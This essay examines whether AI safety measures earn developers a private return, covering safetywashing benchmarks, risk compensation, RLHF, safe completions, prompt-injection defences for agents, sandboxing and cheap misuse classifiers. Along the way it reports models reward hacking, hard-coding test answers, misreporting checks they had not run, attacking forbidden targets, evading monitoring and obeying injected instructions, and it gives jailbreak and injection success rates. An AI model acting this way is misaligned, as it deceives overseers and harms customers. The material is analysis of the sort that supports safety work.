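It is hard to tell whether developers are doing enough safety work if the safety scores they report rise with any improvement to a model. Presenting general progress in AI as progress on safety is called safetywashing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this could happen with the benchmarks then in common use.

Ren and colleagues first collected the results of 26 chat models on general tests, including mathematics, reasoning and medical questions. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to give each model a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in those results. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings match exactly, 0 that they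 are unrelated and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. They called correlations below 0.4 low.

| Benchmark | Property it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups | 0.33 |
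| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

A higher score means greater safety on every benchmark, so the negative figures mean that more capable models did worse. Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. Many also correlated with the amount of computing used in training, so a developer could raise its scores just by training a larger model.

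The choice of measure can matter as much as the property being measured. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it rewards correct answers as well as good calibration, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. The bias test BBQ uses ambiguous questions to measure bias and includes questions with clear answers for comparison. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting results on the questions with clear answers as a safety metric, since those results mostly measure how well a model answers questions.

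An improvement can be valuable even when the correlation is high, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, whatever the reason. But developers would probably have made this improvement anyway to sell a better product, so it is weak evidence of extra safety effort. Counting such improvements as safety can also inflate estimates of the private return. If a "safety" project raises sales by making a model generally more capable, those sales don't show that customers pay for safety. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that making models larger will not solve. The negative correlations for sycophancy and weapons knowledge show that such problems exist.

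The models in that study are now old, and later work finds a less consistent link. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how prone models were to dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability, which it measured by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had classed the same site, then called Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark, and so as a measure of safety.

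*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment among 21 models, but only −0.16 after adding 19 more. The sample is too small to be sure that the link weakened. Within companies, the correlations between capability and safety differed in sign and averaged near zero, while models of similar capability from different companies had different safety scores. This suggests that safety depends on developers' choices and not only on general progress.

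Success on one safety test also does not guarantee success on another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused data from Ren and colleagues for nine benchmarks, including sycophancy and jailbreak tests. Many of these benchmarks correlated very weakly with one another, apart from the three jailbreak tests. A buyer who rewards good results on one test therefore cannot count on getting the other safety properties.

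### Spending safety gains on speed

A real safety improvement may reduce risk by less than expected if developers respond to it by taking more risk, which is called risk compensation. Suppose a developer's chance of causing a disaster is 1% per unit of speed, so at a speed of 10 the chance is 10%. A new technique then halves the risk at every speed. If the developer stays at 10, the chance falls to 5%. If it speeds up to 15, the chance is 7.5%, and at 20 it is back to 10%.

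*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of this problem in which each company chooses how much safety to give up for a more capable system. A breakthrough that makes any given level of performance safer also lets companies push performance further to beat their rivals. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Robert Trager, compares this with seatbelts and bicycle helmets. People may take more risks when they use such devices, but this usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, whereas competition between AI companies could cancel all of it.

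Whether a safety improvement reduces risk depends largely on whether developers still have room to go faster. If further performance would be prohibitively expensive, they are at the model's "performance boundary", and a safety improvement always reduces risk. If they have been holding back out of caution, a small improvement may only lead them to hold back less. A large enough improvement takes them to the boundary, and any further improvement makes them safer. Safety research may therefore help most when developers care least about safety, because those developers are already going as fast as they can. This assumes that the improvement does not also help researchers push the boundary outwards.

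In this model, total risk can even rise, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers that very unlikely in practice. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper on races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find other conditions under which total risk rises. In their model, a leading state and a trailing state can each deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better, and the leader can also choose a weaker but safer version.

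In their example, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. If deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, both states wait at first, and they deploy only a safer version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys its weaker version straight away, and both states deploy their most powerful versions if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful versions throughout. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from just above 20% to just below 17% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements reduce the danger, because both states are already deploying their most powerful versions. When losing is worse, states take the greater risk sooner, so a safety improvement is more likely to help.

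These results come from the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, and a company choosing when to release a product has more options than a state does in this model. Even so, they show that whether a change makes things safer depends on the risk that remains after everyone has adjusted to it.

A private return can add to the problem by giving a developer more resources to race with. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when computing becomes cheaper. Each developer divides its computing between safety and performance:

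performance = B × (computing spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (computing spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A and B are constants. The developer with the best performance is most likely to win a prize, but a disaster cancels the prize and harms everyone.

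If developers are identical, cheaper computing lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β and raises it when θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is 1, and a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster doubles its computing for both purposes. Its chance rises to about 91.5% if θ is 0.5 but falls to about 88% if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues found that the rule held when they calculated the equilibria for many different values, but they did not prove it mathematically.

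A safety measure that cuts a developer's computing bill has much the same effect as cheaper computing if the developer puts the savings back into development. Whether that makes AI safer depends on θ, which nobody has measured well. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low, or even negative, when only safe products perform well in the market, as with self-driving cars. A developer in such a market would lose the return if it became careless. Developers keep savings on computing however they spend them, so those savings don't offer the same protection against carelessness.

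Gan's scenario also suggests that extra safety work is a poor substitute for slowing down. If every developer must put 25% of its computing into safety, up from 5%, the risk of catastrophe is still 54%, far higher than under the common rule that slows everyone down.

### The least careful developer

The effort model adds up everybody's work, so one developer can make up for another's neglect. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish this from two other patterns. Some problems need only a single breakthrough, perhaps a new method of proving that software is safe. A private return to one developer could then be enough, if others can use the result. For other problems, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer, because a fraudster whom four companies' models refuse to help can turn to a fifth company.

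Suppose that protection depends only on the lowest effort among five developers, and each unit of that lowest effort is worth 2 to every developer. With no private return, none will do more than 2. If four of them receive a private return of 3 per unit, they raise their effort to 3, but the fifth still does only 2, so protection doesn't change.

If the fifth developer also receives the return, all five do at least 3 and could reach 5. Any common level from 3 to 5 is an equilibrium, because no developer gains by doing less than the others, and doing more than the others adds no protection. Trust between developers then affects which level they reach, as in the stag hunt.

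The risk of disaster may not depend so strictly on the weakest link. In one version of the model by Jensen and colleagues, each developer has a separate chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone. If five developers each have a 20% chance, the total risk is 67%. Suppose private returns lead four of them to cut their chance to 1%. The total falls to 23%, but it cannot fall below 20% unless the fifth developer also reduces its risk. Halving the fifth developer's risk would now reduce the total more than eliminating the other four's remaining risk.

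In the other version, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the same five developers are equally likely to win, the risk is only 4.8%. But the careless developer may be faster, and if it has a 50% chance of winning, the risk is 10.5%. Returns that reach most developers are more useful in this version, provided those developers are also the likely winners.

When one developer gains more from safety investment than others do, the others may change their behavior too. Jensen and colleagues find that when there is little conflict between safety and performance and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the more productive developer is worse for safety than helping its rival, because the developer that falls behind neglects safety to keep up. But if the leader's advantage is large enough, the rival can barely compete, and the leader can put most of its effort into safety. This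 works only if the leader cares mainly about winning. If it also benefits from more powerful AI in other ways, it may keep prioritizing performance even without a close rival.

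## Which safety measures make AI products better?

Safety measures are most likely to improve a product when they protect the customer. A company that uses AI to write software wants code that works, and people who let an AI system read their email don't want it to follow a thief's instructions. Measures that protect other people from the customer are less likely to improve the product. In the best-documented case of this kind, the product improved because a new safeguard replaced a clumsier one.

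To show that a measure pays in this way, researchers have to compare otherwise identical models with and without it, and find that the model with it is both safer and more attractive to buyers. Few published studies do all of this. Developers often compare a new model with its predecessor, which differs in much more than one safety measure, or they measure the gain in safety and assume that the product improved too. Even complete comparisons usually report people's ratings, not sales. Ratings can suggest that the private return is above zero, but they don't indicate whether it exceeds the threshold of c − s.

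A safety measure can improve a product in three ways. It may produce behaviour that buyers want anyway, such as accurate answers. It may be a training technique that makes a model both safer and more useful. Or it may let a developer sell something that would otherwise be too dangerous, such as an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself).

### Learning from human feedback

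The best-known example of a safety measure that improves the product is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which doesn't make it good at following instructions. In RLHF, people judge the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers those people would rate highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games.

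Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, GPT-3 answered new prompts and was rewarded more for answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

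Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. In tasks such as summarisation, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but it was not significantly less biased.

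This comes close to the comparison described above, because both models started from the same GPT-3 and InstructGPT was better on both counts. Extra training alone does not explain the result, because when Ouyang and colleagues instead trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, raters still preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models almost 80% of the time. But the raters were contractors, not paying customers, and the training put helpfulness first when a request might be harmful. InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original word-prediction training into InstructGPT's training.

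Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained models to be harmless as well as helpful. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful of two answers in some conversations. In others, the crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer, to teach it what to avoid. Small models did much worse on general tests of language and knowledge after this training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did better than before on tests without worked examples and as well as before on tests with them. The training also made models already specialised in code better at programming.

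Bai and colleagues concluded that developers had little reason to release a model without training it on human feedback. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and the other leading developers adopted it or a version in which AI supplies some of the judgements. No one had to force them, because customers find a model without this training hard to use.

### Which part of the training pays?

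Some alignment researchers see RLHF as an early case of a negative alignment tax, where a safety technique also makes models more capable. They think the commercial pressure to build more capable AI is too strong to stop, so the most valuable safety techniques would be those of this kind, since even a developer with no interest in safety would need them to keep up. A related proposal calls an investment an "alignment windfall" if a company expects it both to help align very powerful AI and to raise profits within 3 to 12 months. One proposed example is Elicit, a research assistant that breaks a literature review into small steps. Its users' reputations depend on its accuracy, so a process they can check is much of what they are paying for.

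Critics object that RLHF teaches a model whatever the raters reward. If raters rewarded helpfulness and ignored harm, many customers might prefer the resulting model because it would refuse fewer requests. On this view, the commercial return comes from the helpfulness training, and the safety training is still a cost.

Suppose that training on helpfulness ratings costs 10 and adds 30 to a developer's sales. Adding harmlessness ratings costs another 2 and brings a shared benefit worth 0.5 to the developer. The developer should add them only if they raise its sales by more than 1.5. The 30 from helpfulness training doesn't affect this decision, because the developer gets it either way.

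Anthropic's results partly support the critics. The gains that Bai and colleagues reported on general tests were relative to the original models, which had neither kind of training. They also trained some models on helpfulness alone, and people could push those into harmful answers far more easily. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, likewise describes models trained on both kinds of rating as significantly more harmless than those trained only on helpfulness. So the harmlessness ratings made the models safer, and the models stayed very helpful, but neither paper shows that the ratings made them more valuable to buyers. They may well have, since few businesses would put a model in front of their customers if it behaved like the early GPT-4 that Nathan Labenz tested. That model was trained only to be helpful, and he found that it would suggest assassinating people as a way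 to slow down AI.

Supporters of the negative-tax idea accept that developers can use some techniques without the safety part. They are more interested in techniques where the same mechanism makes a product both safer and better, so that a developer cannot get one benefit without the other. One of their examples is process supervision, in which people check every step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. This should discourage a model from reaching correct answers by bad reasoning, and it rewards reasoning that people can follow.

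Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tested checking each step of a solution on mathematics at OpenAI. They trained one reward model on judgements of each step and another on final answers. Each model picked the best of 100 solutions to each of more than 200 questions from recent mathematics and science exams. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two models had learned from different data, but training on steps also did better in a controlled experiment with smaller models.

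Lightman and colleagues call this a negative alignment tax. The performance gain is well supported for mathematics, but they did not know how far it would extend to other subjects. The safety gain rests mainly on argument, because the experiment measured whether solutions were correct, not how safely a model would behave after such training. Supporters also credited process supervision with the improved safety of o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, but OpenAI's public documentation did not say whether it had used the method.

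A further objection is that a safety measure can improve both safety and sales and still be worth less to a developer than other uses of a fixed budget. Suppose a measure costs 10 and would add 15 to sales, while ordinary product work for the same money would add 20. Choosing the measure means giving up 5 in sales, so the developer should choose it only if the developer's own share of the safety benefit is worth more than 5.

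### Replacing refusals with safe answers

Developers originally taught chatbots to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest in full. This works badly when the user's purpose is unclear. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two questions that asked for the same technical details about igniting the material in fireworks, but one sounded more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 model answered the innocent-sounding question in full and flatly refused the other.

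OpenAI's alternative, which it calls safe completion, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model should help as much as it safely can, perhaps by giving general information without the dangerous details or by suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal. During training, each answer to a safety-related prompt gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for safety, and

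reward = helpfulness × safety

A detailed but dangerous answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe general answer might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so training makes the model more likely to give answers like it.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in this respect and had the same amount of safety training. Reviewers from outside OpenAI, who did not see its safety rules, compared the two versions' answers to real prompts about illicit behaviour. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, the first product to use safe completions.

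| Model | Type of safety training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental model | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental model | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | Safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The comparison between the experimental models is more informative, since GPT-5 differed from o3 in other ways too. Safe completions also reduced the share of clearly unsafe answers by a third. In a separate test on 620 prompts related to biological weapons, safe completions matched refusal training on safety and scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale.

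Some of the helpfulness gain may have little commercial value. In OpenAI's automated grading, the gain was largest for malicious requests, at more than one point out of four, and small for harmless ones. Flat refusals also got the lowest mark by definition, so any safe answer that offered something useful would score higher. On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the automated grader marked slightly more answers as unsafe than before, though the unsafe answers were probably less serious.

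Still, this is close to a complete case of self-enforcing safety effort. The two versions needed the same amount of safety training, so the new method probably cost little extra, and a modest private return would make it the dominant choice. But that return comes from replacing refusals with safe completions. Yuan and colleagues did not include a model without safety training, so their experiment cannot show that a developer would gain by moving from no safeguards to safe completions.

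Other developers have moved in the same direction. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer answers that followed its rules and were more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. OpenAI's safety report on a later model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refused fewer legitimate ones.

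### Reliability as a selling point

Many buyers consider an AI model a bad product if it invents facts or hides its failures. These faults also matter for safety, because people cannot supervise a system that misreports what it has done. The buyer's interest and the safety goal overlap so much that developers would try to fix these faults even without a safety motive.

In OpenAI's tests on conversations where users had reported factual errors by earlier models, Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have run checks that it had not. When a search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI treats honesty of this kind as a selling point. Its announcement of Astra quotes the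 head of applied research at Harvey, a legal software company, who praised the model for pointing out unsupported assumptions.

These results compare whole models, so they don't isolate the effect of any one safety measure. Astra is more capable than Sol, which may explain part of its greater accuracy. A model can also improve in ways customers notice without improving in every way that matters for safety. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and that Astra can sometimes evade monitoring when testers tell it to.

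Reward hacking on programming tasks is a useful test of whether honesty is profitable. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, it might hard-code the answers that the tests expect, so that the program passes but fails on anything else. A customer who receives such code has paid for something that doesn't work. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude 4, quoted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), that the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat in this way.

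One way to measure cheating is to set problems that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests, reports how often the same models cheated with and without an instruction not to. On impossible coding problems, the instruction reduced the cheating rate from 37.5% to 20.0% for Claude Mythos Preview and from 45.0% to 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the instruction, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. These tests do not measure whether the instruction also made the models better at problems they could solve.

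OpenAI added an easier but forbidden target to some very hard hacking exercises. Sol mounted a serious attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in only 1.3% of attempts. An honest model will therefore often return no solution, which is more useful to a customer than a false success but scores worse on benchmarks.

Honesty can also lower a model's scores on public tests. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, found that some models raised their scores on a well-known coding benchmark by looking up existing fixes. When Cursor blocked these lookups, the score of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 91.2% to 82.0%. A developer that trained its model not to cheat could appear about nine points worse than a rival that didn't, even though its customers got better code. Its private return would depend on whether buyers trusted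 the benchmark or their own experience.

### Making agents safe enough to use

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent may read. If the agent obeys them, it might forward private messages or make a payment. The customer is usually the victim, so buyers will probably value protection highly.

How well Anthropic could protect its browser agent from attacks affected what it could sell. When the company began a pilot in August 2025, attacks on the agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In *26th August 2025*, an entry on his blog about software and AI, Willison (2025) called the lower figure a catastrophic failure rate. Anthropic advised against letting the agent work unsupervised, and by default the agent asked before taking risky actions such as buying something.

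By November 2025, Anthropic had improved the classifiers, separate models that scan web content for hidden instructions. It tested the same models with and without the classifiers, using an automated attacker that combined many known techniques.

| Model | No extra safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
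| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improvements informed Anthropic's decision to offer the agent to everyone on its Max plan. In 2026 the company extended the agent to all paid plans and let it act without asking for approval each time, as Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced. By then attackers had stronger methods, which succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 on its own and 16.7% of the time with the safeguards of November 2025. Against the newer Opus 5, 3.8% of the attacks succeeded when the model was on its own, and none succeeded with the latest safeguards.

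The safety gain here is well measured, and Anthropic says the defences gave it the confidence to release the product to every subscriber. It has published no figures for the extra sales, but a general release can earn more than a restricted pilot. OpenAI's spending also suggests that developers value this protection. It trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. Practice against GPT-Red helped cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on OpenAI's hardest test of direct attacks to one-sixth that of the best model four months earlier.

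Persistent attackers can still get through. Gray Swan, a security firm, found that a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 only 4.7% of the time, but the success rate rose to 63% after 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Newer models do better on Gray Swan's tests. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI reports success rates of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol on a similar test.

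A safeguard that makes a product possible can also increase total risk, because the product itself creates the danger. The improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 almost sixfold, from 8.0% to 1.4%. If wider use exposes the agent to more than six times as many attacks, more will succeed in total. This is the risk compensation described in the previous section, except that it happens through wider sales.

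Agents that write software raise a similar problem. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked the user before changing a file or running most commands. This slowed people down, and those who approved dozens of requests a day tended to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes an alternative called a sandbox, which limits the folders the agent can change and the internet servers it can reach. The operating system enforces both limits, so the agent can work freely within them and has to ask only before going beyond them.

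Both limits are necessary because an agent with free access to the internet could send out a user's passwords, and one with free access to files could escape the sandbox and remove the internet restriction. In Anthropic's own use, sandboxing directly improved the product by reducing permission requests by 84%. The safety gain follows from the design, but Anthropic did not publish attack rates with and without the sandbox. Protection is also incomplete, since Anthropic says the built-in sandbox restricts shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) but some of the agent's other tools run outside it.

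Safer training can likewise reduce the need to interrupt users. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and recorded unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments. A rule telling the model when to ask for confirmation cut the rate of these outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. If Astra is almost as safe without the rule, OpenAI could let it ask less often, which would save customers time.

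### Would developers already be using measures that pay?

Economists might doubt that many profitable safety measures remain unused. Companies look hard for ways to make money, so a measure they haven't adopted is probably unprofitable. This doubt applies to the ambitious hope that further safety research will uncover many more measures like those developers already use, such as human feedback and sandboxing. It doesn't apply to the existing measures, whose widespread adoption without enforcement is what the dominance condition predicts.

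Economists have had the same argument about pollution. Michael Porter, of Harvard Business School, proposed in 1991 that well-designed environmental rules could lead firms to innovations that more than repaid the cost of complying. He and Claas van der Linde later gave the example of Raytheon, an electronics and defence company that had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists at first thought this impossible, but found a reusable cleaning agent that improved quality and lowered costs. Critics agreed that such cases exist but argued that firms don't overlook profitable innovations often enough for environmental rules to pay for themselves in general.

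The evidence for the Porter hypothesis is mixed. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries spent more on research after their costs of complying with environmental rules rose, but did not obtain more patents. In a 2011 study of about 4,200 industrial sites in seven countries, Paul Lanoie and colleagues found that stricter policy led to more environmental research, which improved business performance, but not by enough to offset the direct cost of the policy. Rules seem to make firms innovate, but the innovations usually repay only part of the cost of the rules. If AI safety is similar, developers have probably missed some profitable measures, though most of the measures they have rejected would still lose money.

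AI developers may miss more of these opportunities than factories do. Young companies often plan only a few months ahead, and they keep their training methods secret, so discoveries spread slowly between them. It also took time to learn how useful human feedback was. Researchers were using it to train simulated robots in 2017, five years before OpenAI published the InstructGPT results.

The return on a safety measure can also change as models improve. Bai and colleagues found that training on human feedback harmed small models but helped larger ones, and they warn that researchers who studied only small models could draw the wrong conclusion about it. Yuan and colleagues think that flat refusals were appropriate for GPT-4 in 2023, but that later models could reason well enough to give safe partial answers. A developer that rejected a safety measure after testing it, because its return was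 too low, therefore has reason to test it again on each new generation of models.

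## Which safety measures lower the cost of running AI systems?

Few safety measures clearly lower the cost of running an AI system. Filters that catch misuse have become far cheaper, but running one still costs more than running none. Security is more likely to save money, because a developer loses money when criminals use its models without paying or rivals copy them.

Suppose a model's serving cost (what the developer spends to run it for users) is 100, and a filter against misuse adds 20. Engineers then find a way to run the filter for 1. Serving cost falls from 120 to 101 for a developer that already had the filter, but rises from 100 to 101 for a developer that newly adopts it. The improvement reduces the filter's cost, c, but the filter still brings no private return.

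A lower cost can be enough to change a developer's choice, because a measure is dominant when its shared benefit and any private return are together worth more to the developer than its cost (s + r > c). If they are worth 3, the developer will reject the filter at a cost of 20 and adopt it at a cost of 1. But making the filter cheaper can't bring its cost below zero. A safety measure lowers the developer's total costs only if it replaces something the developer would have paid for anyway or prevents a loss it would have suffered.

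### How misuse filters became cheaper

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but determined users can often get around this training. Some developers therefore add a classifier, like those that protect Anthropic's browser agent, to read the conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. The classifier has to process much the same text as the main model, so its cost depends mainly on its size. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a classifier as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of the service.

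Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers system had one classifier for the user's prompts and another for the model's answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples based on a written list of what the model may and may not help with, which allowed college chemistry homework, for instance, but not making chemical weapons. The system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the system needed 23.7% more computing than the same model without classifiers and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000.

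*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved the system. Anthropic first had a single classifier read each answer together with the question, because some harmful answers look harmless on their own. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it used 50% more computing than the original system.

They then saved computing with a cascade, in which a first classifier checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first classifier used about a third as much computing as the better one and passed on about 10% of conversations. If the better classifier uses 3 units of computing per conversation, the cascade uses an average of 1 + 10% × 3 = 1.3 units. The first classifier can flag too many conversations because users don't notice when it passes on a harmless one. Newer models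 and other engineering work saved more computing.

The largest saving came from probes. When a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to predict the next word. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind scores how harmful the conversation seems by adding up the numbers, each multiplied by a weight. The main model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the system. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

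In the final system, a probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier. The system then combines the probe's and classifier's scores, which works better than using either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
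| Question and answer read together | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The table gives costs relative to the original safeguard, not to the total serving bill. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computing needed to serve Claude Opus 4. The safeguard became over 96% cheaper, but a developer already running the original would see its total bill fall by only 18%, from about 124 to 101, where 100 is the cost of serving without a safeguard. A developer that has no filter and spends $1 billion a year on serving would pay an extra $237 million a year for the original system, or about $10 million for the final one.

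Anthropic also reports that wrong refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table shows a much smaller fall, from 0.073% to 0.050%, because the original design refused far fewer requests when Cunningham and colleagues tested it again. Most of the improvement seems to have come from adjusting how readily the classifiers block a request rather than from the new design.

The evidence on detection is encouraging but limited. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts to defeat the final system and found one serious weakness. At the original system's rate, they would have found about four. None of them found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

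### How well cheap filters detect attacks

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on the harder problem of recognising requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests look much like requests for help with ordinary security work. The probes, used on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as language models prompted to judge the same requests.

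The simplest probe averages its score over the whole text, so a short harmful passage hardly affects the result when the text is very long. An improved probe instead uses the highest score from any short stretch of the text. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge.

| | Flash as judge | Simple probe | Improved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged** | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
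| **Legitimate security questions wrongly flagged** | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| **Attacks missed in short prompts** | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| **Attacks missed in very long prompts** | 6.1% | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| **Attacks missed in longer conversations** | 13.5% | 63.3% | 26.3% |

The improved probe did about as well as Flash on short prompts and better on very long ones, but it missed nearly twice as many attacks that developed over a conversation. Training a probe directly on very long prompts also worked, though it made training 22 times as expensive.

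The best-performing system used the probe to decide the clear cases and Flash to decide the uncertain ones, about 8%. It made fewer errors overall than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google DeepMind has since put probes into Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods do little against attackers who keep adapting.

A developer must also decide how suspicious a request has to look before the filter reacts. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because very few requests are attacks and a filter that often interrupts innocent users is of little use. That weighting is reasonable for a company that could lose sales by refusing legitimate requests. The victim of a cyberattack, who has no say in the decision, might prefer a different balance.

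### Replacing work that companies already pay for

A cheap filter saves a company money when it replaces a more expensive one that the company would otherwise run. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing the messages further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* explains how the two companies did this with interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

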